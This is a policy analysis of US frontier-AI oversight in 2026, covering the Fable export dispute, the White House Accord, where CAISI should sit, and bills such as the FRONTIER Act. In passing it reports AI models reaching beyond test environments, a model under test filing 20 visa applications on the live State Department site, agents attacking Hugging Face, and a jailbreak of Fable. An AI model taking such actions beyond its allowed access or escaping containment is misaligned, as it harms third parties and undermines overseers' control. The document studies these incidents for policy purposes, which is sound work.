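Anthropic left the dispute with more voluntary commitments. It promised the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work beside the government's testers, provide computing power for their research and report significant jailbreaks quickly. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

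OpenAI had by then delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Compliance was formally voluntary, but OpenAI could see what had just happened to Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not object to safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

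The US government can therefore make a company withdraw a model even without an AI statute, by using a law written for another purpose. In June it lacked a published test for when a model is too dangerous, a timetable, and any duty to consult its own experts. Anthropic made much the same complaint. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

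### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new official term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

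- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The first item goes further than the June order because it covers training as well as deployment. It also responds to a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. The rest is mostly good corporate practice. The government does no testing, and the outside auditor reports to the company's board. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. A company could therefore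 hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

A signatory that ignores the accord breaks no law, although Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" one day, but in December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the arrangement as voluntary. The accord's main practical value may be to Congress, because six companies that have agreed to audits will find it harder to call an audit requirement unworkable.

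### Three older American bodies

The United States has tried weak review bodies in genetics, computer security and transport. Their authority came from different sources, which explains much of what happened to them.

| Body | Legal basis | Reach | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Charter from the federal health department, 1974 | Institutions with federal money for genetic research | Lost its review of individual experiments in 2019 |
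| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order, 2021 | Major cyber incidents, with companies' cooperation | Lost all its members in January 2025 |
| National Transportation Safety Board | Statute; fully independent since 1975 | Transport accidents, with power to compel evidence | Still investigating |

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, on experiments that combine genes from different organisms. The NIH issued safety guidelines in 1976 and could cut off funding to institutions that broke them. Martin Cline, a researcher in California, lost federal grants after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. Private companies could ignore the guidelines, but many followed them, and bills to bind the rest failed in Congress in the late 1970s. The Food and Drug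 Administration, which has statutory power over human trials, gradually made the committee's case-by-case reviews redundant.

This would be a poor model for frontier AI, because the leading developers build their models mostly with private money. Federal contracts might give the government more influence over them. Bove reports that Anthropic relies heavily on such contracts, but also that the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The government can easily end up using that influence in disputes that have nothing to do with safety.

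The Cyber Safety Review Board, in the US Department of Homeland Security, is closer to today's AI institutes. Its members came from government and industry, and it could not compel anyone to testify. Even so, in April 2024 it published a report that blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, which had cooperated with the inquiry, for letting Chinese hackers into the email accounts of senior American officials. The board was studying another Chinese operation, against American telephone companies, when the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees on the day Trump returned to office. The dismissals ended the inquiry before it was finished.

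The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena records and witnesses, and it publishes its findings even when they embarrass an airline or a government agency. It cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, it recommended automatic systems to stop trains whose drivers miss a signal, and it repeated that recommendation for decades. Congress required the systems in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. The board's statutory independence also has limits. President Trump removed one of its five members in May 2025.

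The NTSB also has an advantage over AI testers because it investigates accidents that have already happened, while they must persuade people to act before one happens. Its record is therefore a better guide to investigating AI incidents than to pre-deployment review.

### Would compulsion spoil cooperation?

Supporters of voluntary review can point first to its speed. Britain had testers at work within months, without waiting for Parliament, and a consenting company can widen the testers' access as soon as they see a need. For example, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with some safeguards removed, which legislators writing a statute in 2024 might not have thought to require.

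The more fundamental argument for voluntary review is that companies are more candid when they cooperate by choice. A company's engineers know where a model is weak, and they are more likely to tell a tester who wants to help fix it than an inspector who may fine their employer. If the law compelled access, companies might send lawyers to the meetings and hand over only what the law required. The review body could also lose trust that it had built over several releases and that would be hard to replace.

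The NTSB is evidence against the strong version of this argument. It can compel evidence, yet manufacturers still send engineers to help with its investigations, partly because it cannot punish them and the law keeps its reports out of damages suits. People's willingness to talk seems to depend more on what an agency can do with the answers than on whether it can demand them. A law could therefore require access for the testers and leave enforcement to another body.

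Critics of voluntary review worry most about the companies that decline to take part. Careful developers are the most likely to invite testers because they have the least to fear, so a voluntary scheme may miss the models that most need testing. Representative Josh Gottheimer, sponsor of the bill for mandatory NSA reviews, told a Washington audience in November that voluntary testing cannot replace national-security oversight, MeriTalk reports. The major American developers have mostly cooperated so far, which weakens his case for now. But cooperating is easy while the tests rarely hurt a company's business, and there is little evidence yet of how a developer would respond to a finding that threatened a billion-dollar launch.

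### What a statute would cure

A statute could require organizations to give a review body access and penalize those that refuse. It could also make the body harder to abolish. The Cyber Safety Review Board might have finished its last inquiry if Congress had created the board.

Codifying CAISI would probably help insulate it from political influence to some extent, as Transformer argues. But a law that merely established the centre would not have protected its director or its publications in 2026, or included Fall in the meeting on 12 June. To prevent such problems, Congress would have to restrict the director's removal, require the centre to publish its findings except for secrets, and require officials to consult it before they restrict a model.

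A statute alone cannot give CAISI good testers. Congress would still have to fund the work each year, and CAISI would still have to outbid AI companies for staff or find people willing to accept lower pay.

A statute would not settle how to measure danger either. AI companies and governments have no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, so in June Anthropic could see a routine repair job in the same demonstration that the White House saw as a threat to national security. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to score each jailbreak on four points: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably low on the second. It might score high on the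 last two, since it needed little more than a request to fix some code and newspapers had described it within days. The proposal does not yet include a way to weigh the four scores against each other, which anyone deciding whether to withdraw a model would need.

The government's testers had Fable for weeks before its launch, and Amazon's researchers reported the flaw within two days of the launch. The testers may have missed the flaw, or seen it and thought it harmless. A legal right to test Fable would have made no difference, because they had already tested it.

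## Which part of the US government should house it?

CAISI had little say when the government forced Fable offline in June 2026, partly because its head answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, War or State. Other bills and drafts would give similar work to the NSA, Homeland Security or a new office in the Commerce Department.

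Five questions help to separate the candidates:

- Does the host have people who can test a frontier model, or can it hire them?
- Does it have secure computers, and staff with clearance to see secret information?
- Does its main job give it a reason to prefer one answer over another?
- How many officials stand between the committee's head and the president?
- Can it publish its findings and share them with allied governments?

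A committee close to the president gets a hearing, but the president's staff can easily pressure it. Moving it further away gives it more freedom, but officials may then ignore its findings, so no distance is ideal.

| Host | Technical staff | Secure computing and clearances | Conflict with main mission | Officials between its head and the president | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Very good, but few | Weak | Moderate | 2 | Good by tradition, poor since June 2026 |
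| Separate Commerce office | Same people, if they move | Weak | Moderate | 1 | Depends on the secretary |
| Energy and its laboratories | Many scientists, few frontier-model testers | Very good | Moderate | 1 | Mixed |
| NSA | Excellent on hacking, thin elsewhere | Very good | Serious | 2 | Poor |
| Homeland Security (CISA) | Thin | Fair | Slight | 2 | Fairly good |
| Director of National Intelligence | Few testers | Good clearances, no laboratories | Moderate | 1 | Poor |
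| New independent agency | None at first | None at first | Slight | 0 | Whatever the law requires |

The numbers are based on the assumption that an Energy Department committee would report directly to the secretary. The other ratings are judgements, and a good director or a generous budget could change several of them.

### The security agencies

The NSA has the best claim to test whether a model can break into computer networks, and the June order already lets it decide which models cross the hacking threshold. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks. If a new model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the public needs the software's maker to fix it, while the NSA may want to keep the flaw secret and use it. The agency already faces this choice with flaws its own staff find. If it hosted an AI risk committee, it would face the choice more often, and with companies' products.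 It also has no particular expertise in biology.

Homeland Security has less of a conflict, because its cyber agency, CISA, exists to protect networks and regularly publishes warnings. But CISA lacks capacity. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and it could not use Mythos for weeks after Anthropic released it. The department also housed the Cyber Safety Review Board and dismissed its members during an inquiry.

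The director of national intelligence oversees eighteen intelligence agencies but has no laboratory for testing models. The director's office could gather secret information about foreign AI projects and pass it to testers elsewhere. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

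The usual objection to all of this is secrecy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*) that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He worries that this pushes aside privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. His objection is hard to answer if an intelligence agency runs the whole review, but it is weaker if the agency runs only the tests that require secret information and another body publishes the rest.

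### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump has already put the director of national intelligence in charge of AI policy, though not of testing. He announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton to lead it. Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had become director of national intelligence two months earlier. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members:

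- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring policy for the civil service

The Force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. None of its four named leaders works at the Commerce Department, which employs the government's main team for testing frontier models.

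The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. The announcement gave the Force no new powers. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force is also expected to examine how companies report AI-related breaches and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

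The Force soon acted as if it had legal power. In October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the department's live website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form failed to load, so it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications. On 9 October, the Force said AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm, as *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the Force called this a national-security obligation and not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

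Its later work has been less dramatic. At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked Michael to design a process for reporting incidents. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents. On 12 November, Michael described progress on national reporting standards, and members discussed how power companies, banks and other operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*.

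On 3 December the Force met the companies that had signed the White House Accord and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. The accord set no penalties in September, and the White House's account of the meeting mentions none.

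The Justice Department could give the Force some real power. On 5 November, it announced its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI and to serve as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. However, National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* shows that the founding memorandum is mostly about foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, with little on whether a developer's own model is safe.

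The Force is better suited to coordinating a committee's work than to housing the committee. It has shown that officials close to the president can bring six companies together and secure deadlines. But it does not test models, and a president can dissolve it as easily as the current one created it.

CAISI itself is also moving closer to the president. Reuters, citing The Information, reports that in about April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the plan to move three of the centre's senior staff. By November, according to the Associated Press, the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence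 and money. It also means that NIST and Commerce now give the centre little protection, even though it formally sits within them.

### Two bills that would keep it at NIST

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved unanimously in June 2026, would leave the centre at NIST under a new name. The bill's $20 million a year is the most the science committee could offer under a spending ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, Transformer reports, so the figure is a poor guide to what the centre needs.

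The bill would give the centre more standing than its budget suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft of 16 June would require the White House to include the centre's director whenever it brings agencies together on AI policy. It would also let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office. If this had been law on 12 June, when officials met about Fable, Chris Fall, who then led CAISI, would have had a good claim to attend. The White House might have replied that an emergency meeting was not an "interagency process", the draft's term.

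Other parts of the draft bear on staff and openness:

- The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil-service rules and pay them as much as the vice president's official salary, roughly $290,000.
- The director could publish the centre's evaluations, but would need a developer's consent to publish anything the developer had supplied.
- The centre could share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that US law treats as adversaries.
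- The centre would have 180 days to define which AI systems count as frontier systems.

Fifteen experts would be a large addition to a staff of about 30, and the higher pay would help more than a new name would. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, tried to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too, according to Roll Call. The publication clause is weaker because it would allow the director to publish but not require it. The commerce secretary, who appoints the director through the head of NIST, could pick someone inclined not to publish.

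The draft bill also says the secretary "may" study moving the centre out of NIST, so the study is optional, although news coverage makes it sound more definite. It would cover only two options, both inside Commerce: transferring the centre to another of the department's agencies, or making it an agency of its own. Energy, War and State are not among the options.

The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would also establish the centre at NIST by law. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, reintroduced it on 26 February 2026. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), the centre would develop voluntary standards, performance tests and rules for documenting AI systems. NIST, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and private companies would together run shared facilities,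 called testbeds, where developers could check their systems for security risks.

The House bill is mainly about security, including classified tests, biological and nuclear threats, and how American models compare with foreign ones. The Senate bill is more of a research programme, with prize competitions, public datasets and testbeds for discovering new materials. The testbeds are its most useful idea for choosing a host, because they would let CAISI's staff use the Energy Department's expertise without changing employers.

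Both bills would give one centre two jobs. The House bill would require it to measure the risks of AI and also to "ensure continued leadership" by the United States. The Senate bill would have it assess AI systems and help companies and consumers use them. These jobs are usually compatible, since an unreliable product is bad for sales, but they conflict when an evaluation would embarrass a leading American company just before an important launch.

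### The Energy Department option

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would use the Energy Department instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would give the department 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The programme would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would test them for loss of control and use as a weapon, try to break their safeguards, and give each developer a formal report.

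Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require a model to pass, though, so a developer that gave the department everything it asked for could release the model even after a terrible result. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, which might include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

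The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and does not appear to have had a vote there by December 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

Its choice of host, the Energy Department, still deserves serious consideration. The department looks after the country's nuclear weapons and has 17 national laboratories, with supercomputers, staff with security clearances and buildings secured against spying. In 2025 its nuclear-security arm helped Anthropic build a classifier that detects dangerous questions about nuclear technology. Contractors run all but one of the laboratories, so most of the scientists there are not civil servants and can be paid outside the federal pay scale. That could make it easier to hire the people CAISI struggles to attract.

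The Energy Department would still have to build a team that knows frontier models. CAISI is small but has some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, according to Transformer. Allies might also find an Energy Department programme harder to work with, because special secrecy laws cover nuclear-weapons information. Britain has a long-standing agreement that lets it share some of those secrets, but most American allies have no similar agreement.

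### Can one department promote AI and police it?

The Department of Commerce exists to help American business grow, so critics doubt that it can also identify problems with American AI. The Atomic Energy Commission is the best-known case of a US agency that tried to both promote and regulate an industry.

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over the wartime atomic-bomb programme from the army. A 1954 act let private companies build nuclear power stations. It also made the commission responsible both for encouraging the new industry and for licensing its reactors and keeping the public safe.

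By the early 1970s the arrangement was in trouble. Utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and engineers disagreed about whether the emergency cooling systems would work if a major pipe broke. In 1972 the commission began long public hearings on this. Some researchers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the official safety assumptions, and critics accused managers of discouraging such doubts. The commission had meanwhile given priority to a new kind of reactor, the breeder, over safety research on the reactors utilities were already building.

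The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. Its licensing and safety staff went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975. Its research and weapons work went first to another agency and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy. The department that Hawley and Blumenthal want to use therefore took over the work of the part of the commission that promoted nuclear energy.

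The split did not immediately change how the regulators thought. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found traces of the old promotional attitude at the new commission. Later critics made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no duty to see power stations built had too little reason to approve them. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. Separating the two jobs removed one source of pressure on the regulators but did not settle how cautious they should be.

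The Atomic Energy Commission is an imperfect comparison for Commerce. It paid for much of the technology it regulated and could license every reactor, while Commerce does not build frontier models and CAISI cannot license anything. There is also little sign so far that Commerce's pro-business outlook has made it lenient with AI companies, since Lutnick's department issued the June directive against Anthropic. CAISI's troubles in 2026 look more like political control from above than capture by industry.

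The conflict would grow if CAISI gained power over companies. A department that wants American AI to sell around the world can tolerate an occasional critical test report, but it would find a decision to block an important export much harder to accept. The old commission's history is therefore a strong argument against letting the commerce secretary decide which models may be released, but only a weak one against voluntary testing at NIST.

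#### Would a more distant body lose staff and access?

Defenders of the present arrangement reply that a body kept away from industry soon knows too little about it. The relevant skills go out of date quickly, most people who have them work for the developers, and companies give access to unreleased models to testers they trust. A centre may win that trust more easily if its parent department also helps American firms abroad. OpenAI, which has much to gain from a friendly reviewer, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

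Whether a reviewer needs AI companies' goodwill to get access depends on the law. Nuclear companies kept opening their plants to inspectors after 1975 because they could not operate without a licence. If AI companies remain free to refuse access, the reviewer needs their goodwill and could lose it if its host agency is hostile to them. If Congress requires access and punishes refusal, goodwill is useful but not essential.

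Staffing is a harder problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission largely avoided it by inheriting the Atomic Energy Commission's experienced regulatory staff and their files. A new AI agency could also inherit CAISI's staff, but it would start with about 30 people, and some might leave rather than move.

### The closest calls

Two options are about equally good for a committee that tests models with developers' consent. An independent agency becomes a comparably good option only if Congress gives the committee power over model releases.

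Moving the centre out of NIST but keeping it in Commerce would remove the one official between its director and the secretary, and might bring a larger budget. A House draft that has not been introduced would make such a move and also have the centre license private auditors. But the centre would lose the name of an agency that many industries trust to measure things fairly, and it would sit closer to a secretary who makes political decisions about AI. While the centre's work is voluntary, NIST is the slightly better home if Congress gives the director the seat at White House meetings that the House bill offers. If the centre begins to license anyone, it should leave NIST, because companies may be less willing to share their problems with the rest of the agency if it also decides who may do business.

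The Department of Energy is the strongest alternative to Commerce. It is better at guarding secrets and perhaps at paying scientists, but NIST, which is part of Commerce, has the people who already know how to test frontier models and have worked with Britain's AISI. It would be easier to move only the secret tests than the whole centre. CAISI's staff could run nuclear and biological tests at the national laboratories and publish the unclassified results from NIST. Britain gets some of the same benefit by sharing people between offices. Transformer reports that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director in 2025.

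The answer would change if a law let the government demand model weights. Anyone who stole a frontier model's weights could run it without its developer's safeguards, so foreign spies would have a strong reason to target the agency that held them. An Energy Department laboratory would be a much safer place to keep them than NIST.

An independent agency is a poor choice for a committee that only gives advice. It would need new offices, computers and managers before it could test anything, and it would have no cabinet secretary to defend it. An independent agency is more attractive if the committee can delay or forbid a release, because the people who decide that should not also be responsible for export sales, military advantage or the president's relations with a particular company.

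*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal from Dartmouth College by Verma, Salha and colleagues, would create an agency with some of the independence of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. A board of engineers, doctors, lawyers and security experts would review the riskiest systems before deployment. But its members would serve for only two to four years, compared with 14 for a Federal Reserve governor, so one president could replace the whole board in a single term. The proposal would also have both the House and the Senate confirm the members, although the Constitution gives that task to the Senate alone.

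The agency would regulate deployment but not development, so it would not cover models that companies use only to build their next ones. A better version would have longer, staggered terms for its members and a right to inspect models during training. Congress would also have to work out how far it can lawfully protect members from dismissal by the president.

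## What powers would the proposed US laws give it?

Independence matters most for a committee that can delay or forbid a release, but few US proposals would give any official that power over routine releases. Most would require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and would let officials stop a model only in an emergency. The proposals also differ in what happens if officials do nothing, which may matter more than the size of the fines.

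Review is voluntary for now, and the presidential order of June 2026 may cover fewer models than it seems to. David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, wrote that officials meant the order only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not every new version, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

### Incentives and disclosure

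The mildest design gives companies a reason to seek review without requiring them to. Matthew Scherer, an American lawyer, proposed it in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). A new agency would certify AI systems as safe, and companies could choose whether to apply. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove that the company had been negligent. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay damages even if they had been careful.

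Scherer's scheme would suit products whose harms a company can afford to pay for. It would suit frontier models less well, because the worst accidents could cost far more than the company is worth. The agency would also need a reliable safety test before it could certify anything.

California, New York and Illinois have worked out similar rules for frontier developers, and OpenAI would rather have Congress adopt those rules nationally. Its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this "reverse federalism". The California and New York laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Khan (2026) notes that Sam Altman was meeting congressional leaders around the time the blueprint was published.

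That week Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan also released a nearly 270-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It borrowed most of its definitions from the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" frontier developer as a company that had trained one and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

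The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and undergo an outside audit twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it until fiscal 2029. That was five times the amount in the House science committee's bill. But CAISI's work would have been mainly voluntary standards, evaluations and reading the auditors' reports, and the draft had no section on stopping a dangerous model.

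### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower but tougher bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser is director of US policy at AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

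The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the thresholds, with money measured over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents |
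| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed auditor, who reports at least every six months |

A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Large developers would also send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This would partly fill the gap that voluntary testing leaves.

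None of this would require a developer to show the government a model before releasing it. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and receive the reports. For most of the rules, a violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day.

#### Emergency orders

The bill's real force is in its eighth section. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of three ways:

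- the model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- it evades the control of its developer or user

The June draft's version of the first item did not include cyber weapons, so a model that helped a human hacker would apparently not have counted, however much damage the hacker could do.

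The secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the secretary thought there was no time for that, the order could take effect at once, with a written explanation. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to show the developer its evidence and prove that the order was justified.

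A provisional order would last 45 days at most. To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. If a developer asked for a hearing and the secretary had not ruled by day 45, the provisional order would lapse, and the secretary could not issue another one based on the same facts.

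Ignoring an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day for each violation, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison. A developer that just meets the "very large" threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine would exceed its entire revenue. For companies with many times that revenue, the prison term might be the stronger deterrent.

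One section fits the June dispute over Anthropic's Fable, and the sponsors probably had that dispute in mind. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer set a 90-minute deadline under a law written for another purpose without explaining themselves to Congress and giving the company a hearing. But this protection would depend on the government's stated reason. If officials said they were keeping a model away from a hostile country, and did not claim that a catastrophe was imminent, they could argue that they could still use export controls.

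The bill would also leave the decision to one politician, the secretary, who would have to consult the under secretary but could ignore the advice. The bill does not mention CAISI. A final order would need a technical assessment only if the secretary had published a method for judging the danger, and the assessment would have to use that method. This would give the secretary an incentive not to publish one.

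#### What the July bill leaves out

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the office that would run the scheme appears in a single line of the bill's definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint its head without the Senate's approval. The bill provides no general budget for the office, although developers' fees would cover the cost of registration.

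The office could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but could not lower them. Raising them would spare small companies as training became cheaper. But companies are also learning to get more from the same amount of computing. A future model might therefore be dangerous and still fall below 10^26 operations, in which case only Congress could bring it within the law.

Under the FRONTIER Act, any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who saw the company break its safety framework before anything had gone wrong would have no such way to report it, and the bill drops the June draft's protection against retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the gap when it objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a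 violation.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers related to catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The June draft would have displaced a wider range of state laws, but only for three years, while the FRONTIER Act sets no end date. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, the ban on state rules might remain in force.

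The FRONTIER Act also omits language on keeping models contained. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted to add it after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). An emergency order can shut down a model that has already escaped its test environment, but a containment rule could require a better environment from the start.

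### Trahan's revisions and the SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026 Trahan set out revisions that would strengthen the bill in three ways. An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed head, would run the scheme. The government could issue corrective orders. The federal rules would become a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum.

Corrective orders would probably make the most practical difference. Under the July bill, a licensed auditor can recommend a fix, and the developer must describe how it has responded or intends to respond. The auditor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill itself does not oblige the developer to follow the recommendation, though the under secretary's rules might. If the developer refuses, the government's next serious option is an emergency order, which it can issue only when a catastrophe is imminent.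 A corrective order would let officials deal with a serious fault earlier.

Three other House members, Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia), published a rival plan on the same day. Their SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. Jacobs promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She also described the bill as a floor for state law.

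In that announcement, the sponsors neither name the official who would use the emergency power nor set time limits for it. They were still collecting comments on the text, so it is too early to judge whether their version would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act's. "Serious and immediate" could be a lower threshold than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or the final text could repeat those numbers.

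### Who should be able to order a halt?

Anthropic's own draft bill would allow only a federal judge to order a halt, and only above set thresholds of harm. The company's experience in June gives it an obvious reason to prefer this. A judge would hear both sides, and a commerce secretary who wanted to punish a company over an unrelated dispute would first have to produce evidence.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the secretary had made it final, except on constitutional grounds. The developer might therefore lose up to 45 days of sales to a mistaken order, which is a long time when a competitor may release a better model within weeks. Once the order was final, only the federal district court in Washington could hear the case, and it could overturn the order only if the secretary had acted unlawfully or unreasonably.

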